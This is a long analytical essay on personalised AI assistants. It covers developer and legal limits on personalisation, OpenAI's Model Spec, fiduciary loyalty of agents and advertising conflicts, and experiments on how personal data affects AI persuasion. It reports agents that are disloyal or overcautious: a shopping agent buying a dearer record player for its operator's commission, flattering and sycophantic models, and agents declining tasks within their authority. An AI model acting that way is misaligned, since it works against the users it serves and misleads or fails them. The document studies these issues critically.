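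They draw the user's free zone as the area where several regions overlap. In set notation, for developer d in country j, that is

`Z(d, j) = C(d) ∩ L(j) ∩ O(d)`

where `C(d)` is everything the developer's model is able to do, `L(j)` is everything the country's law allows, `O(d)` is everything the developer allows, and `∩` picks out what belongs to both sides. In Britain, screening by religion usually falls outside `L(j)`. The opinion piece is inside it, so the answer depends on `O(d)`. Kirk and colleagues expect one developer to allow a model with far-right or far-left values and another to permit only centrist ones. The tone of the rent letter is in the free zone almost everywhere.

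The landlord can also switch to any other developer available in his country, so if nine refuse to write abuse about Muslims, he can go to a tenth that allows it. Or he could run an openly available model on his own computer, where he would set the limits an organisation normally sets and only the law would restrict him. By 2023, the far-right platform Gab had its own image generator and had said it wanted to train a "Christian LLM". A developer's limits therefore do little to stop a determined user. They matter far more for the many landlords who would never look for a special tool but would accept a biased shortlist if their usual assistant produced one.

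The top tier protects people only as well as the law does. South Africa's Group Areas Act of 1950 reserved districts for particular racial groups, and a landlord's agent that followed it would have had to screen tenants by race. Kirk and colleagues also mention supranational rights frameworks, which would help in such a case if the developer gave them priority over national law. The middle tier raises a different worry, because a company that can set limits for profit may also have its own reasons to loosen them.

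### Mill, Kant and Rawls

Kirk and colleagues also briefly suggest how several philosophers might justify these limits, leaving the details to later work. They read John Stuart Mill's harm principle as allowing people to personalise a model for self-determination as long as they don't harm others. This protects the woman who thinks music is sinful and rules out the screening. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that the press should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish a man for saying it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. By the same reasoning, the landlord should be free to publish his article in a newspaper, but the assistant should refuse to turn it into a leaflet for Mr Rahman's door.

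They read Immanuel Kant as supporting a private right to personalisation, provided that the user acts on principles that everyone could follow and that respect other people's dignity. The landlord would have to accept that any owner may turn away tenants for their religion, and that he could be turned away for his own if he ever needed to rent. A stubborn enough landlord might accept that. He would find the appeal to dignity harder to answer, because he is rejecting Yusuf Ahmed without having read his application.

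On their account, John Rawls could defend a right to have one's political outlook represented in a model's answers on democratic grounds, so long as it doesn't threaten the stability of society. Stability alone is a weak test. In a town where most people dislike Muslims, landlords may be able to turn away a small Muslim minority without threatening stability, whereas the reformers of 1955 upset a great many people. Rawls himself wanted stability "for the right reasons", with citizens supporting their institutions because they find them just. He also asked which rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Few people would choose a rule that let landlords refuse Muslims if they might turn out to be Muslim themselves.

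Kirk and colleagues also cite Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas, attributing to both the view that personal choices must improve the common good and not undermine it. If developers applied this standard strictly, it would set the narrowest limits of all. It could exclude even a preference for a café with no radio, since it is hard to say how that improves the common good.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

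OpenAI's rules for its part of the middle tier are unusually detailed. They rank instructions by source, in what the company calls a chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build products on its models can set further ones, and users steer the model within both. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes hard rules, which businesses and users cannot override, and two kinds of default.

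| Kind of rule | OpenAI's examples | What a user can do | The landlord's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb or breaking the law | Nothing | Screening by religion, where it is illegal |
| User-level default | Truthfulness, objectivity | Override it with an explicit instruction | A one-sided opinion piece |
| Guideline | Tone, style | Change it by asking, or simply by how they write | The tone of the rent letter |

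The table's last column applies these levels to the landlord, but its entry for the opinion piece is less certain than it looks. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists hateful content about protected groups separately from the rules that users could change. A reasoned case for changing the law and a tirade against Muslims would probably fall into different categories, but many real articles contain some of each.

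The distinction between explicit and implicit steering matters more for a personal assistant than for an ordinary chatbot, because a personal assistant is always making inferences about its user. OpenAI says that truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift", and that if a user wants a different factual stance, an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. The change is visible to the landlord, who asked for it, but not to someone who reads his article without knowing that he told the assistant to leave out the other side.

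OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company removed most of its detailed style guidance because it considers each user's language, culture and feedback better evidence of how to answer them. Users therefore have more freedom to shape the assistant's manner.

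The objectivity requirement remains firmer. Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model isn't supposed to adopt one on a guess that they would like it. Clubic gives the example of a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision. She should get both sides' arguments unless she has explicitly asked for a partisan view. OpenAI adds that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. In the terms used here, the model should understand the Democrat's politics but answer from that perspective only when she asks. The landlord who asks whether Muslims pay late should likewise get the ordinary answer, whatever his profile contains.

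Assumptions about a user's personal priorities are less restricted. When someone is comparing job offers, Infobae reports, the model can use her earlier remark that she likes predictable hours, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. Under the same rule, the landlord's agent would have to write something like "I left out eleven applicants because you seem not to want Muslim tenants." Some landlords would be ashamed to read that, and it would be very useful evidence in court.

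Mowshowitz thinks the new version is close to the old one in practice, since users can still explicitly override user-level principles and guidelines are still weak defaults. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The examples of the Democrat and the pregnant colleague support his point, since few people would defend the opposite answer. He also regrets that OpenAI dropped "love humanity" as a principle and that it described the change as deleting style guidance.

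Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's character. *SpecEval* says the company trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and gives it traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. With the deliberately cool reference for Mr Rahman, a model with good judgement may identify a wrong that no rule mentions. But relying on character makes responses harder to predict than relying on written rules, which a landlord can look up. Two versions of an open-minded and thoughtful model may respond differently to his article.

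Neither method guarantees the behaviour that the developer describes. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October rules and that it is exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In OpenAI's own tests, later models comply better, though it notes that part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. *SpecEval* (2025) finds that significant gaps remain between models' behaviour and their developers' published specifications. It cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

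An assistant would be most likely to adopt the landlord's values by agreeing too readily, without anyone having decided that it should. In the memory tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, users' stored beliefs swayed the answers of nearly all the models. OpenAI's rule for the Democrat is meant to prevent this fault.

The people who write the rules are a small group too. OpenAI says that dozens of its staff have contributed text to the Model Spec, that anyone in the company can propose changes, and that it makes many revisions in response to public feedback. Its collective alignment project collects outside views on how its models should behave, because OpenAI thinks that both the defaults and the boundaries of personalisation should reflect a wide range of perspectives. Wide consultation would help with the article, where reasonable people disagree about how much offence an assistant should help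 to cause. It isn't enough for the screening, because Yusuf Ahmed would still have lost the flat even if all the landlord's neighbours had voted for it.

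## Does a personal assistant work for its user or for the company that runs it?

Under OpenAI's chain of command, a landlord can't override the company's ban on illegal screening, and a business's instructions rank above a user's. A business can therefore give an assistant instructions that work against the person using it. Businesses usually put these instructions in the system prompt, text that the model reads before the user's message and that the user doesn't normally see.

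### The dearer record player

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a user who asks a shopping agent for a record player costing less than $500. The agent finds the same model at $425 and at $450. It buys the dearer one because the company that runs the agent has told it to favour that seller. The effect is the same as if the agent scored each offer by

`score = −price + λ × commission`

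where λ is the weight it gives to the company's income. Suppose the dearer seller pays the company $40 a sale and the cheaper one pays nothing. The two offers then score −450 + 40λ and −425, so the agent buys the dearer record player whenever λ is above 0.625.

The user has no reason to complain, since she got what she asked for and spent less than her limit. A million customers like her would overpay by $25 million in total, and each might still give the agent five stars. The company could measure the effect by switching the instruction off and comparing the purchases. An outsider would have to have the agent shop for hundreds of items whose lowest prices the outsider already knew.

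American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would count the purchase as disloyal if a human agent had made it. An agent must act for the benefit of the person he represents, the principal, in everything connected with the job, and may not use the position for private gain. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent you send to buy 100 widgets with $10,000. He finds them for $9,000, bills you for the full amount and keeps the difference. The $1,000 was yours, even though you paid no more than you were prepared to. The law imposes a general duty of loyalty because a principal can't list in advance every way an agent might take advantage of her.

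An agent can be disloyal without anyone making money. Riedl and Desai also consider a model that picks the more expensive seller because that seller campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause the developer's training taught the model to favour. The user then pays $25 for a commitment she didn't make. If the assistant knew that she gives to animal charities, it could tell her about both offers and let her choose.

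Some agents, by contrast, openly work for the seller. OpenAI's rules of February 2025 included an example in which a company's own sales assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product. Customers expect this, just as they don't expect a shop clerk to send them to a competitor. They are wronged only if they believe the agent is working for them.

Riedl and Desai suggest that developers train loyalty into their models alongside helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with an exception for unlawful requests. This would help with the animal-cruelty case, where the fault comes from the model's training. It would do less for the original case, where a loyal agent would have to disobey the company that runs it. Agency law also works partly by making disloyal agents pay, and software has no money, so the duty would have to fall on the company.

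### Information fiduciaries

In 2016, the American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online companies should be "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, doctor or lawyer, holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person. Balkin argued that people hand personal information to online companies, depend on them and can't check what they do with it, much as patients depend on doctors. He concluded that the companies should owe their users some of the same duties.

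Lina Khan and David Pozen published a well-known critique of Balkin's idea in 2019. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) groups the objections under three headings: structural conflict, enforcement at scale, and the risk that the fiduciary label will crowd out stronger measures. Structural conflict is the most serious. A drug company's hospitality may occasionally tempt a doctor, but a social network funded by advertising makes money from its users' attention all the time. If it owed them real loyalty, it would be in breach almost constantly, and a duty weak enough for it to meet might change very little. Enforcement is hard because a court can examine one trustee's accounts but not two billion relationships. And politicians might settle for a duty of loyalty instead of breaking up the companies or banning the practices.

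Defenders of fiduciary duties to users can reply that directors must already keep their companies within the law, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they do for shareholders, as safety law does. Regulators could also inspect how a company designs its product without judging each user's case. Lange mainly responds by narrowing his claim. He applies fiduciary duties to assistants that people use over a long period, not to online platforms in general, and proposes them in addition to regulation and competition policy. Erickson (2026) also narrows the claim in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, arguing that companies take on these duties when they design a chatbot to behave like a personal adviser.

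### From control to an implied promise

Lange's argument starts with the developer's control over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it should intervene, all of which the developer can change later. Users are vulnerable to these decisions because they can't see the training data or the internal tests. They can adjust their settings, keep things to themselves or leave, but none of this protects them from a decision made for reasons that have nothing to do with their welfare. They also come to rely on the assistant as they put more into it, from custom instructions to months of conversation.

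These conditions aren't enough to make the developer a fiduciary. Employers have considerable control over workers' lives, and workers may rely on their jobs, but the law doesn't generally require employers to put workers' interests first. Lange therefore adds an undertaking: the developer must have promised, explicitly or implicitly, to act in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably rely on that promise. He finds the promise in the design of assistants for advice or companionship, which seem attentive, constant and concerned for the user, and so invite her to trust the company behind them. On his reading, fiduciary law can hold a company to such a promise even if its terms of service deny making one.

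The argument is weakest at this step, because an assistant can be attentive without working for its user, just as a waiter is attentive to diners but works for the restaurant. Lange looks at what the assistant is for, how much personal information it invites and how long people are meant to use it. He thinks an ordinary assistant passes this test once someone has used it for months with custom instructions and a store of personal context. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks proposes a similar test that also considers marketing and how users rely on the product, and he warns that people may reasonably expect less of a "doctor bot" than of a doctor. Under Marks's test, Zuckerberg's promise of an agent that understands everything its user cares about would be useful evidence for a user.

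Some legal scholars argue that fiduciary duties are only the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained. If so, a user could presumably accept a less loyal assistant in exchange for a lower price. Lange leaves the dispute open, but it matters a lot for free assistants that carry advertising.

### Loyalty, care, candour and good faith

Lange says that once a developer is a fiduciary, it owes its users four duties. The case of the boy who told his homework assistant that he hates maths shows how a developer might breach each one.

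| Duty | What the developer owes | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its own interests above the user's | It drops the algebra because pupils then open the app more often |
| Care | To make competent, informed decisions | It has the data to see that pupils are falling behind but never looks |
| Candour | To tell users what they need to know to protect themselves | It changes how the assistant teaches without telling anyone |
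| Good faith | To use its authority only for purposes the user could expect | It overrides his settings to steer pupils towards engineering, which it thinks the country needs |

A developer can breach the duty of loyalty without hurting anybody. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she owns is in breach even if the investment does well, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision that wasn't influenced by her own interests. The developer's reason for dropping the algebra therefore matters as well as the effect on the boy. If it relied on pupils' ratings without realising they were misleading, it was careless. It became disloyal if it found out and kept using the ratings because it would lose users with a better measure. Training the assistant directly to keep pupils in the app is a conflict of interest from the start.

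The duty of care includes a duty to find out about harm. Someone who reads her own chats one at a time may not notice that she has drifted over six months, but the company can see the pattern across many users. Finding harm requires watching people more closely, and Lange accepts that this gives the company more power over them. A developer may limit what it can see to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm.

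A warning on the first day is not enough for candour, because users forget that an assistant tends to flatter them or think that a particular compliment is an exception. Lange concludes that training an assistant for engagement in a way that produces flattery breaches the duty of loyalty, and that the flattery itself breaches the duty of candour.

### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Fiduciary law requires a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgement, and if she can't do that, she must stop the activity that causes it. For example, a financial adviser could stop taking commissions on pensions, let an independent colleague choose the pension, or stop advising on pensions.

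Lange recommends that developers separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant treats people, have outsiders review the training, record the reasons for each decision, and make named people answerable for them. These measures counteract the conflict of interest without removing it. He doubts that they will be enough, because an adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas a developer may train the assistant on the same metrics its revenue depends on. If engineers can't separate the training from those metrics, the conflicted activity has to stop, which presumably means training on retention or revenue, not running an assistant at all. Charging a subscription wouldn't solve the whole problem either, since models learn to flatter from ordinary human ratings however the company makes its money.

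### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy or where to go on holiday. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reports that the company announced its first advertising test in January 2026. The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by 21 October OpenAI was extending ads to 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the ad business had reached an annual rate of $1 billion.

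That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, though many of them don't see advertisements. Go, the cheapest subscription with advertisements, costs $96 a year in the United States. Advertising still gives the company little reason to treat users badly, but it is growing quickly.

OpenAI says that it labels advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It also says that it doesn't give advertisers users' conversations or sell their personal data. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, the system selects advertisements based on their content, the current conversation and what the user seems to want. If the user has ad personalisation switched on, it may also draw on her wider use of ChatGPT. Someone planning meals for a first marathon might see an advertisement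 for grocery delivery.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, this is very different from the record player. The runner gets the same meal plan she would have got without the advertisement, and she can ignore the delivery service. But OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. OpenAI then earns money from them when she clicks, and nothing when ChatGPT persuades her that she already has what she needs in her kitchen. On Lange's account, this financial interest is a conflict if it can shape how the company trains or configures the assistant, even if no answer has yet changed. Personalisation strengthens the interest, because what the assistant learns in order to help her also helps to choose advertisements that she will click.

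Outsiders can't easily verify that advertising doesn't affect an assistant's answers. A tester could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertisements, using the same model for both, and count how often each account was recommended an advertiser's product. But this test would miss any change the company had made for all accounts.

Advertisements appear only on the Free and Go plans, so people who can't afford a better plan get the assistant with the stronger conflict of interest. In September OpenAI also began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers. A sponsored agent can openly represent the seller without being disloyal, but users have to be able to tell it from their own assistant when both appear in the same app.

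### Is telling the user enough?

Erickson would have a chatbot disclose a conflict of interest at the top of its message, for example when someone asks about small-business loans and the company that runs it has taken money from payday lenders. If the conflict is serious enough, the chatbot could decline to answer. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because it works only for people who have the time and knowledge to assess it and an alternative to switch to, and because an agent's user may never see the options the agent rejected.

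One brief discusses Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy goods from other companies' websites without the customer leaving the Amazon app. Amazon has combined this agent with an assistant that uses people's shopping history and audio data to recommend products. Customers don't find out how the combined system weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising affects its choices. The brief describes a structural incentive to steer customers but doesn't show that the agent has done so.

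A list of the offers the agent found would show the buyer of the record player that she could have saved $25, while a general notice that "we may earn commission from some sellers" would not. But people use an agent so that they don't have to read such a list for every bottle of shampoo. This is a good argument for forbidding the conflict of interest in routine purchases and relying on disclosure only for larger ones.

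### Would a loyal assistant overrule its user?

If an assistant must act in a person's best interests, it might refuse to do what she wants. Erickson uses the example of someone who asks for the best vape. An assistant concerned only with her health would refuse, but Erickson thinks it should answer and may warn her of the risks, like "a trusted and responsible advisor". Erickson thinks it should refuse requests such as advice on self-harm, and for cases between these extremes would consider how severe, likely and immediate the harm is and whether it falls on other people.

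The answer also depends on which kind of fiduciary the assistant resembles. A guardian makes decisions for a child, whereas in American agency law an agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". A buying agent asked to get a vape can say that vaping is foolish but can't buy chewing gum instead. Most of what people want from a shopping or travel assistant fits the agency model, and in those cases loyalty to the user limits the company's power to overrule them.

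Lange reaches a similar conclusion from the principle of good faith. He imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is better for people. It expects to lose engagement, announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. Nobody profits or is deceived, but Lange still counts it as a breach, because users who had already set up the assistant to work in a particular way never authorised the company to improve them. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but according to her own ideology. The developer should consider offering the new behaviour as an option.

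By this reasoning, if the gambler who promised his sister he would stop asked his assistant in March to hold him to that promise, he has a claim to be reminded of it. A company would have less justification for deciding on its own to lecture everyone who asks about odds, unless the law required it.

Good faith protects only existing users, though. Lange allows a developer to launch a stern assistant, since people then sign up for it as it is. In his account, the developer's duty of care also requires it to act when its monitoring reveals serious harm, such as a user losing touch with reality. The developer has to judge whether the user can't see her own trouble or just disagrees with the developer, and a company could easily present paternalism as care. Lange suggests independent review of these judgements, which would be better at catching bad policies than bad decisions about individual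 users.

Models can also be too cautious without acting on any view of what is good for the user. In Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a set of 47 scenarios based on fiduciary duties, the model under test sometimes declined tasks within its authority because of concerns about authorisation. The project warns against generalising from so small a set. A human agent who refused a routine task because a minor detail was unspecified would also be failing in his duty.

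### Agents that users control

Fiduciary duties restrict what the company may do but leave it in charge. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes putting the user in charge instead. A platform is a company that stands between people and the things they want, as Amazon does in shopping and Google in search. A platform agent is controlled by such a company. An agent advocate is controlled by the user and represents only her, preferably running on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Muse runs Meta's model on a computer in Meta's service, so it is much closer to a platform agent.

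Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to make existing problems worse. A shopper on a website can open another tab, but if an agent does all her searching, she doesn't see the options it skips. After several years, the agent also has so much information about her that switching to another means starting over. An agent advocate, which works for her, could compare sellers across platforms, block tracking, and move her to a better service without her having to do the work.

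Such an agent would need support that most users can't provide for themselves. Suppose a woman wants an advocate to buy a record player for her. It needs a capable model whose owner can't suddenly forbid this use, so Kapoor and colleagues favour openly available models and public investment in building them. It also needs computing power, since good models may remain too large to run on her laptop. Shared technical standards would let a shop recognise the agent and confirm that it acts for her. Regulators might have to stop the shop from blocking it, and data-portability rules would let her take her history to a different agent.

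Kapoor and colleagues raise the main objections to their own proposal. People may prefer the platforms' agents because they are convenient and well funded. Nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. A company selling agents that advocate for users could also later give in to the same commercial pressures as the platforms. They answer that any movement towards user control helps, so long as it is safe.

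The commercial objection is harder to dismiss because they expect few people to build their own agents. Most users would get one from a small company and would have the same reasons to ask whom it works for. A model on the user's own computer avoids that problem, but Lange's duties don't clearly extend to it, and nobody else would be watching for harm. For most people, a hosted agent with enforceable duties and a real option to switch seems more achievable than an agent with no company behind it.

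### Amazon against Perplexity

Platforms have already tried to keep outside agents away. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued, alleging that Perplexity had covertly accessed customers' accounts, created security risks and ignored requests to stop. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* also reports Amazon's claim that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity said that Amazon wanted to block its agents because software, unlike a human shopper, doesn't look at the site's advertisements.

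A federal judge barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026, and an appeals court lifted the ban in August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, the court held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon under the federal law against computer hacking. It was the first federal appeals court to consider the question. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges also said a ban "would impair consumer choice". In September the court left its ruling in place.

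The reasoning helps advocates of AI agents because it treats an agent as an extension of the person who sent it. But the decision concerned a temporary ban, and the lawsuit continues. The decision also doesn't require Amazon to make its site work for outside agents. Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, since a shop has good reason to check whether an agent at the checkout really represents the customer. The ruling also doesn't address whether Perplexity's agent serves the customer's interests once it is on the site.

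### Laws and bills on loyalty

The United States has no general law that requires an assistant's developer to be loyal to its user. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that its cases against AI companies in 2024 concerned exaggerated marketing claims. A company that doesn't claim to find the lowest price would be harder to pursue for deceptive marketing, though the FTC might still call the hidden preference unfair.

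Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would combine a duty of loyalty with a right of access. Platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to admit outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says these agents would work "on the same terms as a user" and that users couldn't waive the providers' duties. A user therefore couldn't give them up for a cheaper service. Warner's office adds in its summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), that agents would have to register with the FTC, could use personal data commercially only where strictly necessary, and would have to let people switch to a competitor.

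Genasci Smith and colleagues quote a clause that forbids an agent to behave in ways that benefit it "to the detriment of the user". Choosing the $450 record player would clearly break that rule. But if both sellers charged $425 and one secretly paid the company $40, the buyer would lose nothing, so the clause might not apply. Agency law would forbid a human agent to keep that money without her consent. Warner's office also says that agents would have to act transparently and in the user's best interest, which might cover the secret payment. The draft's prospects in the Senate are uncertain.

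The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a July draft in the U.S. Congress, would prohibit chatbot companies from processing a user's chat log to decide whether to show an advertisement. That would apparently rule out the grocery advertisement for the marathon runner, even if the company kept no long-term profile of her. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, Public Citizen's tracker of state legislation, lists a North Carolina bill introduced in 2025 under the heading "Duty of Loyalty".

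New York has gone further, but only for minors. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 takes effect in January 2027. It bans flattery and stops companies from optimising a chatbot for engagement in ways that override its safety rules, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. The law doesn't impose a duty of loyalty, but it prohibits some disloyal conduct. It also bars chatbots from using health information or "matters personal to the user" that a minor disclosed in an earlier session. If a court read that phrase broadly, a homework assistant in New York could not use a boy's earlier remark that he hates maths, either to give him less algebra or to help him overcome his dislike of it.

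## Does knowing a user make an assistant better at persuading them?

A company that earns money when people buy things has a reason to make its assistant persuasive, and the assistant can draw on what it remembers about each user. Suppose the company wants to sell travel insurance to Maureen, a retired teacher of 68 who has talked to its assistant for eight months. The assistant can focus on medical cover, because she once mentioned her sister's broken hip in Spain and has never worried about lost luggage. It can stress the cost of a Spanish hospital, because she compares prices before buying anything and will probably care more about that than about peace of mind. Its tone should be brisk, since she dislikes gushing, and a good moment to raise the subject would be the evening after she books a flight.

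Nothing in this plan is false, and the same plan could help talk her into a flu jab. What matters here is how much the profile adds to what a good persuader could do without it:

`gain from the profile = effect with the profile − effect without it`

To measure whether a profile of the user makes an assistant more persuasive, an experiment has to compare the same persuader with and without the profile. Some of the most quoted results come from comparing an AI that has a profile with a human who has none, so they don't separate the effect of the profile from the difference between the AI and the human.

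### GPT-4 in ten-minute debates

The best-known figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 900 Americans to debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then gave each of them a random question, a side to argue and an opponent, who was either another participant or GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In half the debates the opponent could see these personal details, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use them to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the ten-minute debate.

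The table gives the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with debating a human who did not have the facts.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

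The 81.2 per cent therefore combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no facts to six. Dividing the first row by the second (1.812 / 1.219) isolates the effect of the facts, a rise of about 49 per cent in the odds. The 2025 paper reported this difference as statistically significant, with P = 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, have since reported that this was a calculation error and that the correct value is P = 0.07. The interval runs from a fall of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 127.6 per cent, so the result is consistent with the facts having no effect and with their doubling the odds. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish an advantage from personalisation.

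Papers that cite the experiment don't always make clear that it compared GPT-4 with human opponents. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reports the 81.2 per cent as the effect of GPT-4 with personal information, and mentions a human opponent only when it gives a second figure from the same experiment. An earlier review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), concluded that personalisation "was crucial" because GPT-4 beat humans by a statistically significant margin only when it had personal information. That doesn't follow, because one result can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is small enough to be chance.

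The facts, if they work, may do so by changing which issues GPT-4 raises. Salvi and colleagues suspect this because its writing style was much the same with and without them. In Maureen's case, that would mean choosing whether to bring up the hip or the luggage.

### Odds and percentage points

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, describe the baseline correctly in one place, but in another they call the result an 81.2 per cent increase in the probability of persuasion. That would be a much larger effect. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

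`odds = p / (1 − p)`

If 30 of every 100 people who debate a human end up on the opponent's side, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, which converts back to a probability of 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44 per cent. So an 81.2 per cent rise in the odds means about 14 more people persuaded in every 100, whereas the same rise in the probability would mean about 24 more.

The same odds ratio means different things at different starting points:

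| Persuaded by a human | Persuaded after an 81.2% rise in the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 6.8 |
| 30% | 43.7% | 13.7 |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 |
| 90% | 94.2% | 4.2 |

The gain is less than 15 points from any starting point. The third row also explains another figure people quote from the paper, which is that GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. This is the same odds ratio in a different form, so articles that give both numbers are repeating one finding.

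For the six facts alone, the odds ratio of 1.49 would raise 30 per cent to about 39 per cent. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 19.

The choice of number also affects the size of later studies. Dalmiere and colleagues used the 81.2 per cent to decide how many people to recruit, converting it into a standardised difference, which expresses an effect as a fraction of the ordinary spread between people:

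`d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π`

An odds ratio of 1.812 is equivalent to a Cohen's d of 0.33. A researcher testing personalisation itself should start from 1.49, which is equivalent to 0.22, and would need more than twice as many participants for the same chance of detecting the effect.

### Larger experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further toward the model's position than a control group did.

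The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest added the participant's starting opinion and her written explanation of it to the model's prompt. Another trained the models on successful conversations, about half of which came with the participant's opinion, her reasons and nine facts such as her age, party and trust in AI. The last used a reward model, given the same information, to score at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to persuade her most.

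Personal data added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the effect of the conversation, and no method of using it added more than 1 point in any study. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a baseline instruction to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies built around the listener, drawing out her views before arguing and appealing to her moral values, did worse than the baseline.

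Hackenburg and colleagues' points measure how far the average person moves along a scale, while those in the odds table measure how many people cross a threshold. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the six facts moved people 0.36 points further than a human without them did, on a scale 4 points long. That is 9 per cent of the scale, but it again includes the effect of switching from a human to an AI.

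One reason the gain is so small may be that users soon reveal the relevant personal details themselves. A woman who opposes an inheritance tax because of her father's farm will probably mention the farm in her second message, so giving the model her personal data beforehand would supply that fact only about a minute earlier.

The evidence conflicts on whether tailoring a single message makes it more persuasive. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment in which Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and found no significant gain from tailoring its messages. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across four studies with 1,788 people, messages ChatGPT had matched to the reader's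 psychological profile had significantly more influence than untailored ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the two results without resolving the conflict. They may differ because a psychological profile is a better guide than age and party to what appeals to someone.

### AI against champion debaters

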